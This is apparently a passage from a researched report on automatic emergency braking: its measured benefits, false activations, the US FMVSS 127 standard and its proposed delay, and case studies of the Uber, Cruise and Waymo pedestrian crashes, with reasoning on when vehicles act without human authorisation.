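Dividing the benefit of a warning by that of automatic braking gives a rough value for r, the chance that a driver responds to a warning in Inagaki and Sheridan's model. With these figures, r is 27/50, or about 0.54. An earlier 2022 PARTS study found a reduction of 16% for a warning alone and 49% with AEB, which puts r at about a third. These estimates are crude, partly because cars with only a warning tend to have older technology. If they are about right, a car that had to wait for the driver would lose roughly half to two-thirds of the benefit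 of automatic braking, even if every driver who responded did so quickly enough.

The results for pedestrians are weaker. PARTS found that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%. In a 2022 study of nearly 1,500 pedestrian crashes, Cicchino found a 27% reduction. PARTS also counted cyclists, which may explain some of the gap. In Cicchino's data, the systems worked about equally well in daylight and under street lights, but she found no benefit on dark, unlit roads, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. About three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so missed activations are a serious weakness.

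None of these studies was an experiment. Where AEB was an optional extra, the people who paid for it may have been more careful drivers. IIHS and PARTS agree on rear-end crashes, which makes a large effect hard to doubt, though the exact percentage is less certain.

### When the car brakes for nothing

In 2019, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 550,000 Nissan Rogues after complaints that the cars braked with nothing in the way. Including Nissan's own records, the agency had 843 complaints, with 14 crashes and 5 injuries. Nissan said that railway crossings, bridges and low-hanging traffic lights could trigger the system, and offered new software.

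A similar investigation of Honda began in 2022 with 278 complaints. Two years later, NHTSA extended it to nearly 3 million Accords and CR-Vs, with reports of 47 crashes and 93 injuries. Tesla recalled 11,704 cars in 2021 because a software update could make them brake without cause. It sent both the update and the repair over the internet.

AEB probably prevents far more crashes than the 47 reported to NHTSA. Cicchino estimated that warnings and AEB on every US vehicle would have prevented almost 1 million rear-end crashes in 2014. With about 260 million vehicles on the road, that is one prevented crash a year for every 260 vehicles, or about 11,500 a year for 3 million Hondas. Complaints surely miss many false activations, but even if only one in a hundred of the resulting crashes had reached NHTSA, the total would be 4,700 over several years, well below the number prevented in a single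 year.

However, in Cicchino's 2017 study, cars with both a warning and AEB were hit from behind 20% more often. At face value, this increase would offset two-fifths of the reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead. Some of the increase may come from sudden but necessary stops, but the cause is uncertain because cars with only low-speed AEB were hit less often. Studies of AEB often use crashes in which the car is hit from behind as a comparison, on the assumption that AEB does not affect them. If AEB makes these crashes more common, those studies overstate its benefit.

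### What the US standard requires

The carmakers' 2016 pledge set a low bar. According to ClubAlfa, a car qualified if its AEB cut its speed by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Congress ordered a binding standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out the standard, which applies to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes).

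| What the car must do | Speed |
|---|---|
| Warn and brake for a vehicle ahead | 10 to 145 km/h (6 to 90 mph) |
| Warn and brake for a pedestrian | 10 to 73 km/h (6 to 45 mph) |
| Avoid touching a vehicle ahead if the driver does nothing | up to 80 km/h (50 mph) |
| Avoid touching a vehicle ahead if the driver brakes too weakly | up to 100 km/h (62 mph) |
| Avoid touching a pedestrian, by day and in the dark | up to about 65 km/h (40 mph), depending on the test |
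| Not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or when passing between two parked cars | 80 km/h (50 mph) |

The no-contact rule is the hardest part to meet. A car that slows from 80 to 10 km/h before it hits the target fails, even though it has prevented nearly all the harm. The 62 mph figure, which dominates the public argument, is less extreme than it sounds because the driver in that test is already braking. The driver's braking is good evidence that the hazard is real, so there is less reason to delay automatic braking.

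In the false-activation tests, AEB may add no more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration to any braking by the driver. The steel plate imitates the trench covers that road crews use, because these covers reflect radar strongly. The two tests are only a baseline, since the standard sets no limit on how often a car may brake needlessly in ordinary traffic. A car could pass both and still brake needlessly for bridges and traffic lights.

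The standard also bans any control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off, except in police vehicles. A control with another purpose may still switch it off. For example, a towing mode may do so if the carmaker finds that AEB isn't safe with a trailer. Without the ban, drivers annoyed by false alarms could switch off a system that protects everyone in front of them. Disabling automatic braking can have grave results, as it did in 2018 when Uber tested a self-driving Volvo with the car's factory braking disabled while Uber's own computer drove. However, the ban means that a driver whose car keeps braking for no reason must wait for the carmaker to repair it.

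### The industry's objections

Within weeks, carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider the standard. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), later asked a federal appeals court to review it. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* (2026), a translated Reuters report, gives the main arguments. The association calls the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology and considers the 62 mph requirement unrealistic. Its head, John Bozzella, expects the standard to make cars brake unpredictably and confuse their drivers, and says carmakers may stop selling some models.

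In 2024, the association warned that cars would cause rear-end crashes by braking well before other drivers expected it. The argument about unpredictable braking has a sound basis in the table of last moments, which shows that a car that must avoid all contact at 80 km/h has to brake about half a second before the driver loses the chance to swerve.

NHTSA replied that the requirements were practicable and that its own tests supported this. The association answered that only one of the cars in those tests had met the stopping requirements. That car's success shows that the requirements can be met, but not that the whole industry can meet them across hundreds of models. It also does not show how often the car brakes needlessly, which is the problem the industry had emphasised. NHTSA gave carmakers about five years to comply, longer than it had first proposed, but refused to accept a low-speed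 impact instead of requiring cars to avoid the collision entirely.

According to the National Law Review, NHTSA granted parts of the petitions in November 2024 but left the standard largely unchanged. The court case has been on hold since February 2025, when the Trump administration asked for time to review the standard.

### The proposed delay

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to give carmakers two more years. Large manufacturers would have until 1 September 2031 instead of 2029, and small ones until 2032 instead of 2030. The proposed rule is open for comment for 60 days after its official publication, so the comment period cannot end before late January 2027. As of early December 2026, the 2029 deadline remained the law, although FenderBender reported the extension as already decided and the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency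 Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the same.

NHTSA's main reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. In 2024, NHTSA had described AEB as mature enough to require in all new cars. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a news report in a magazine for truck drivers, also describes a legal concern from the proposal. US carmakers certify their own vehicles and may not sell a model that they cannot certify. The agency fears that they could be unable to certify some models in 2029.

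The proposal may lead to more than a delay, because NHTSA is also asking for data on false activations, the dangers of unexpected braking, and whether the requirements are practicable.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. This alliance of insurers with consumer, medical and police groups points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and that carmakers had more than five years to prepare. The alliance also finds it odd that the government is speeding up approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking, while delaying the same technology in ordinary cars. It also wants the rule's requirements left intact.

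The 90% figure is weak evidence, because a car can count as having AEB while falling far short of the new standard. NHTSA's evidence is also incomplete, because failures in 2025 models show that carmakers have work to do but do not establish that they would be unable to finish it by 2029. A later deadline also weakens their incentive to finish.

NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. If that is right, and carmakers make no improvements until required to, two model years of cars with weaker AEB would mean about 720 more deaths and 48,000 more injuries over the cars' lifetimes. Since PARTS found that AEB has been improving without a mandate, the harm from delay is probably lower. It would be lower still if rushed systems braked needlessly more often, but nobody has data on that.

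### Why nobody asks the driver

Throughout this dispute, carmakers and regulators have argued about when and how well a car should brake, but neither side proposes that the driver should approve the braking.

A car has too little time to ask its driver for permission before emergency braking. To avoid a collision at 100 km/h, it has to start braking fully 1.7 seconds before it would hit the obstacle. Drivers in urgent takeover experiments needed 2.25 seconds on average to take over, so the car would have to ask about 4 seconds ahead, when the obstacle is 111 m away. Nearly every approach is still harmless at that distance, so the driver would face a constant stream of requests.

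The driver can already approve the braking by pressing the brake pedal in response to the collision warning, which is in effect a request for approval. An extra "approve" button would be no faster than the pedal and would do less.

AEB brakes fully only when the driver has not responded to the danger or the alarm, perhaps because of a phone, a sudden illness or sleep. Even if most drivers would give a good answer to a request for authorisation within a second, most of those who reach this stage won't. In the cost model, d is therefore much lower here than the average for all drivers.

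The last reason is that needless braking usually does little harm. Many false activations last less than a second, and the driver behind often has room to react. This is the weakest of the reasons, and it doesn't hold when a heavy vehicle is close behind.

### Heavy trucks

The harm from a false activation depends heavily on how quickly the software detects the error and releases the brakes. Suppose a car travelling at 90 km/h brakes fully for a shadow, with a loaded truck 30 m behind it at the same speed. If the truck driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking and the truck then slows at 5 m/s², it hits the car at a closing speed of about 59 km/h. If the car releases its brakes after one second, the gap is still 26 m, and the truck driver needs only about 10 m of it to avoid a collision.

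If a needless stop in front of a truck is half as bad as the crash it was meant to prevent, the car should brake only when the hazard is more than 33% likely to be real, compared with 1% in the earlier example. Asking the driver still would not help, because the driver would have to check the mirror as well as the road ahead. A rear-facing radar can measure the gap behind at once, and the car could then require stronger evidence before braking, or brake less hard. The tests in the US standard put no vehicle behind the car, so this feature does not help a car pass them.

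The case for braking without the driver's authorisation is weaker when the truck itself has AEB. Truckers told regulators that guardrails on bends and shadows from overpasses had triggered their brakes, according to Land Line. In 2023, NHTSA began to investigate certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle, which in some cases brought the truck to a complete stop in its lane. The investigation was still open in late 2026. Eighteen complaints are weak evidence of how often this happens, but a truck stopped on a motorway could cause a fatal crash.

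Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a driver whose truck jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after braking when nothing was in its way. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, says its members fear an 80,000-pound (36-tonne) truck stopping for no reason. Its vice-president, Lewie Pugh, told Congress that results from cars do not apply to trucks, because every load behaves differently. The liquid in a tanker moves around, for instance, so the tanker has to stop differently from a van trailer full of paper towels.

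In *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023), NHTSA and FMCSA, the US agency for truck and bus safety, proposed to require AEB on heavy vehicles anyway. They later decided to revise the proposal, and truckers were still waiting for the new version in September 2026.

Truckers' objections to AEB have some support beyond false activations. In a 2020 IIHS study of US trucking companies by Eric Teoh, trucks with only a collision warning had 44% fewer rear-end crashes than trucks with neither system, and trucks with AEB had 41% fewer. Adding automatic braking to the warning had roughly doubled the benefit in cars, but it made no visible difference to the number of crashes in these trucks. Professional drivers may respond to warnings more reliably. But the companies chose their own equipment, so the two groups of trucks may have differed in other ways. AEB can also reduce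 the speed of a crash it fails to prevent.

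## The 2018 Uber crash: a test car that was not allowed to brake hard

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person on board, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The software was designed to leave hard braking in an emergency to her, but it did not alert her when it detected the emergency.

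The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The table follows the report's timeline, with speeds converted from miles per hour.

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects Herzberg. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
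| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Lidar, a laser scanner, detects an unknown object. The software assumes that it is standing still. |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | The software classifies her as a vehicle, again standing still. |
| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | Still a vehicle. The software predicts that it will drive along the next lane. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object. |
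| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | The software classifies her as a bicycle, standing still. |
| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | Still a bicycle. The software predicts that it will ride along the next lane. |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around it. |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle, fully in the car's path. Steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second pause in braking begins. |
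| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | The pause ends. An alert sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | Vasquez turns the steering wheel, which switches off the automated driving. |
| 0.7 s after impact | 60 km/h | Vasquez brakes. |

The car lost a little speed before the impact only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The sensors detected Herzberg 4.4 seconds before the software recognised the danger. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects, most of them stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for a prediction, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It had no assumed path for people crossing away from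 a crosswalk, and in any case it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

### Why the car held back

Uber's software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision needed more than 7 m/s² of deceleration, or needed the braking to build up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, it began what Uber called *action suppression*. For one second it withheld braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It then had two options:

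- If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
- If not, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. It would not brake hard merely to make the collision less severe.

The one-second pause made a collision harder to avoid. If the hazard was real and did not change, a car that could not stop within the limits before the pause could not do so after it. The first option was therefore useful mainly when the hazard moved away or the software had misjudged it. In the worst emergencies, only the operator could brake hard.

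Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. This was a reasonable worry with experimental software, and the NTSB accepts that a brief pause may make technical sense. In about the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 recorded crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking. But fear of false alarms cannot explain why the car still did not brake hard after the pause, when the check had confirmed the hazard.

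Braking without the pause would have made the collision that killed Herzberg less severe, but preventing it required the software to recognise the danger earlier. When the pause began, the car was about 22 m from her. Police tests showed that it could slow at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m if the brakes had reached full force instantly. But Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach even 7 m/s², longer than the time left. A rough calculation suggests that without the pause, the car would have hit her at 50 to 55 km/h instead of 63 under the same limits, and at about 35 km/h with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash.

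### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which worked when a person drove. Both switched off whenever Uber's software took control. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, gives two reasons for this. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brakes also had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands.

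Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h.

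These results are probably a little optimistic, because Volvo tested its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB also gives the system's largest speed reduction for a pedestrian as 28 mph (45 km/h), so a car travelling at 70 km/h would still hit the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. But a separate test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the general conclusion. It sent a standard XC90 towards a dummy pushing a bicycle at the speed of the Tempe car, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

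Uber could have replaced the emergency braking it switched off, but its own software braked less hard and did not brake to soften an impact it could not avoid. Switching off a second system because it interferes with the first is defensible only if something else can do its job, and here that job fell to Vasquez, the safety driver.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Uber required operators to watch the road, keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over to avoid a collision. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet and were not allowed to use a phone. A second employee did the recording until the autumn of 2017, when Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. According to Fortune (2019), Uber's competitor Cruise used two operators.

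A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Phone and streaming records showed that a television programme was playing throughout the trip. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch where the crash happened one lap later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The last of these glances began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds.

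The NTSB calls this a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to supervise an automated system less carefully than one should, usually because it seldom fails. Vasquez had completed the same route in automated mode 73 times. Each uneventful trip made watching the road seem less necessary, and looking away had no visible consequences until the software failed. Making an automated system more reliable can therefore lead people to supervise it less carefully.

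The investigators cite controlled experiments that found the same effect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers do several tasks on a computer while an automated system checked for faults. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. Volunteers were good at noticing the failures when checking for faults was their only task. The investigators also cite Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), which compared active control with passive monitoring in air traffic control, as evidence of complacency.

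Complacency is only a partial explanation, because Vasquez also deliberately broke the rules by streaming a programme while supervising the car. Other operators broke them too. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones, although it rarely checked the videos. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

### What a usable warning would have needed

Fortune (2018) quoted the investigators' preliminary finding that the system was "not designed to alert the operator". Their final report records an alert, but only 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 m from Herzberg. Vasquez had already looked up by then. She reacted quickly enough, turning the wheel about a second after looking up, but she had looked up too late.

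About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that it was about to stop driving itself, and the operator took control 3 seconds later. That situation wasn't urgent, but it shows that a sound could bring her back to the task. To stop in time, she had to brake fully at least 1.1 seconds before impact, so with the same response time she would have needed an alert at least 4.1 seconds before impact. An alert at the start of action suppression, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have left her only 0.1 seconds to respond. Even Volvo's warning would have left her only 1.4 seconds, less than most drivers need.

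At 4.1 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as a stationary vehicle outside the car's path. If it had sounded an alarm for every such object, operators would soon have learned to ignore it. Slowing down would have been a better response to the software's confusion. Braking gently, at 2 m/s², from 3.9 seconds before impact would have brought the car to Herzberg's path about a second later and at about 37 km/h, even without harder braking. She might have been clear of it by then. This approach would have delayed the car by a few seconds whenever the software could not identify an object, a minor delay for a test car with no passengers.

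An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash without any alert. Four days later, a police officer drove the same car along the road at night and could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 m away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so that distance is a generous estimate. The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

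That calculation looks cautious because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before impact. A braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in that time, so a driver could have waited about a second longer and still stopped.

The crash is strong evidence against relying on a person to notice an emergency unaided, but much weaker evidence against human supervision in general. An attentive person would have understood at once that Herzberg was crossing the road, which the software failed to recognise in 4.4 seconds. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it. They may have been making up for this weakness in the software for months.

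### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it had changed the car and how people supervised it.

The new software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber removed action suppression, let the car brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s² per second. Volvo's warning and emergency braking now stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should control the brakes in each situation, which solved the problems that had justified switching off Volvo's system within nine months at most.

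Uber ran the sensor data from Tempe through a later version of its software, which classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The developers already knew about this crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one. Uber also reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed the pause, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph (40 km/h). A needless stop is much less dangerous at that speed, so this does not show that the original worry was unfounded.

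After the crash, Uber kept human operators in its test cars and went back to using two per car. It limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and also sent a report to a supervisor. With these changes, Uber took on the work of keeping drivers attentive, where previously it had relied on a rule and occasional checks.

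### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the operation of the automated system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing causes, and blamed all three on the company's inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

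Arizona did not require companies that tested with a person on board to submit a safety plan. Federal guidance only invited them to write a safety report, and nobody assessed the reports. The investigators recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate these reports, and that Arizona require companies to have an application approved before they begin testing.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday (2023), the court could reclassify the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Her lawyers disputed part of the official account, saying she had been looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger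 seat.

The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had only one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that with one person in the car, such a crash was only a matter of time. Both claims fit the evidence. Unlike a driver with 1.3 seconds to approve an emergency stop, Vasquez had enough time to prevent the collision, so Inagaki and Sheridan's warning about unfair blame does not apply to her. But she did not decide to switch off Volvo's braking, remove the second operator or leave the videos unchecked, and the criminal case punished nobody for those decisions.

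## The 2023 Cruise crash: a robotaxi that moved when it should have stayed still

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. It braked hard without human authorisation, as it should have, whereas Uber had kept its car in Tempe from braking hard for fear of false alarms. The pedestrian survived, but Cruise's car also drove on without authorisation, which almost certainly made her injuries worse.

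Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise commissioned both firms, and neither assessed its general safety practices. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the firms' timelines and drew the safety lessons they had left out. The table uses both sources, with speeds converted from miles per hour.

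| Time from impact | Robotaxi's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | 9 km/h | A pedestrian starts to cross against the signal, ahead of the robotaxi and a Nissan in the lane to its left. |
| −5.3 s | 22 km/h | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. |
| −4.7 s | 24 km/h | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan. |
| −2.9 s | 28 km/h | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking. |
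| −0.78 s | 30 km/h | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead of it. |
| −0.25 s | 31 km/h | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer to the right. |
| 0 s | 30 km/h | It hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | 0 | It stops. |
| 1.83 s | 0 | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her at up to 12 km/h. |
| Within 5 s | still moving | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its cameras and microphones. |
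| 5.8 s | still moving | It detects a problem with its wheels and begins to stop. |
| 8.8 s | 0 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 m) beyond its first stop. |

The Nissan's driver fled. To avoid hitting the pedestrian, the robotaxi would have had to start braking as soon as she landed in its lane, but it reacted half a second too late. No remote worker could have approved the braking in time.

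Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi's software predicted paths for the two that could cross. But it only checked whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, and did not consider what might happen if they hit each other.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, which together are longer than the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts. Its calculation has the same flaw as the NTSB's for Tempe. A driver who reacted within about 2.3 seconds of the Nissan hitting her could have stopped in time.

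### How the software misread the impact

The robotaxi's response to a collision depended on what it had hit, where on its body the impact was, and how severe the impact seemed. On this occasion it went wrong as follows:

1. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the software began to lose track of the pedestrian. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. It braked because something was occupying the road ahead, although it no longer knew what.
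2. When the robotaxi detected an impact, it looked up the latest tracked positions of nearby objects to work out where the impact was. She was so low and so close to the car that its lidar could see only one raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane.
3. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one.
4. After a frontal collision of this kind, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. For a side collision, it chose to pull over in the outermost lane.
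5. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed where it was. But its map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, so it set off to find a better place.

If the software had located the impact correctly or had a correct map, the robotaxi would have stayed still. According to Exponent, recognising the woman it hit as a pedestrian would have made no difference, because the collision rules already treated anything smaller than a motor vehicle as a person and the robotaxi still moved off.

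The rule seems a more serious flaw than the two errors that triggered it, because sensors and maps will sometimes be wrong, and a car that has just hit someone is especially likely to have lost sight of that person. Koopman argues that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath it.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. The robotaxi finally stopped because of a mismatch between the speeds of its wheels, caused by her body resisting its movement. Without that, it could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m) while looking for a place to stop.

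### Why Cruise wanted the car to move

Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue its trip. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this state only has to reduce the risk of a crash and need not be the safest one available. Cruise's version included moving out of traffic where possible.

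After most minor collisions, such as a van scraping the side of a robotaxi, both vehicles should clear the lane, as human drivers usually do. A car that stays put may cause a second crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had a particular reason to worry about stopped cars, since San Francisco officials had complained for months that its cars blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews.

Comparing the expected harms shows where this reasoning fails. Suppose dragging a person counts as 1,000 units of harm, and standing in the lane for a minute until a remote worker answers counts as 1. Waiting is better if the chance that someone is trapped is above roughly one in a thousand. The chance is probably lower than that after a scrape with a van, but it is far higher after hitting something that may be a person, whichever side of the car the impact seems to be on.

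The day after the crash, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and a colleague decided to keep the fleet running. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) later estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, could have one such collision about every three and a half months to three years.

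### Would a remote worker have kept the car still?

Cruise had people who could have answered a request for permission to move. They connected to the robotaxi within 5 seconds of the impact, which was no more than about 3 seconds after it first stopped. But it had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, so it was already dragging the pedestrian when they connected.

According to notes of an internal interview, one remote worker saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", while another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm this with either worker. If the notes are accurate, video and sound gave the workers the information that the collision software, which relied on lidar, lacked.

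There is also evidence that the remote staff might have made the wrong decision if asked whether the car could move. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team labelled it minor, apparently because the remote staff had described it that way. Koopman found no sign that the remote staff called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander. A worker deciding whether the car could move might have looked more carefully than one filling in a report, but nobody tested this.

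Even so, the case for waiting is strong, because the car was stationary. A slow answer would have done little harm, and a worker who was unsure could have left the car where it was. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without checking. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) gives two alternatives that could have prevented the dragging: waiting for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian, or keeping a safety driver in the car.

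One Cruise employee planned to tell NHTSA that the car had pulled over because remote staff had described the collision as minor. That could not have been the reason, because the car moved before anyone had connected to it.

### The missing part of the report

The robotaxi sent Cruise's remote staff a 3-second video within seconds and a 14-second one about three minutes later, but neither showed the dragging. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, yet news of the dragging did not spread through the company until 3:45 the next morning, after an engineer had worked out from technical data that the car had moved.

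Managers knew about the dragging by about 6:30 a.m., but Cruise kept telling reporters until the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. In meetings with regulators that day, its staff tried to play the full video over poor internet connections and did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement and found no proof of intent to deceive, but it did not interview the regulators.

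The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) that it was suspending Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect, though Cruise could still test with safety drivers. The DMV objected to the pull-over and to Cruise's failure to disclose it. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, ordered the company to explain why it should not face penalties, and Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

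Cruise paused all its driverless cars in late October and recalled the collision software on 950 units in November. It said the robotaxi would have remained stationary in this crash with the new version. Cruise described the remedy only as an update to the system that detects collisions and chooses the response, and did not mention any need for human approval. The recall therefore seems to have made the software better at choosing a response while still letting it act without authorisation, so the car could still have moved if the software had misread a crash in a different way.

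NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025 because the recall addressed the defect and Cruise had ceased operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025). It had reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise's cars and pedestrians, including five collisions. These crashes are too rare for a company to learn from experience when it is dangerous for the car to move afterwards.

### A car that stayed in its lane

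The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 that went very differently after the impact. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road between stopped cars near her school as an empty robotaxi run by Cruise's competitor Waymo approached at 17 mph (27 km/h). The robotaxi braked by itself, hit her, and stopped in its lane almost at once. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

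A Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Giving such directions is a form of *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice but does not steer it.

Waymo says the car braked to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) also quotes the company's claim that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). If harm grows with the square of the speed, the impact did less than a fifth of the harm that one at 14 mph would have done. The NTSB's preliminary account gives no impact speed, so these figures still need an independent check.

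Waymo's figures also suggest that the car would have stopped before reaching her if it had been going slightly slower, at 15 mph (24 km/h), and had braked equally hard from the same point. The speed limit was 15 mph in a school zone that ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the crash site. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars behave near schools and what this one did after the impact.

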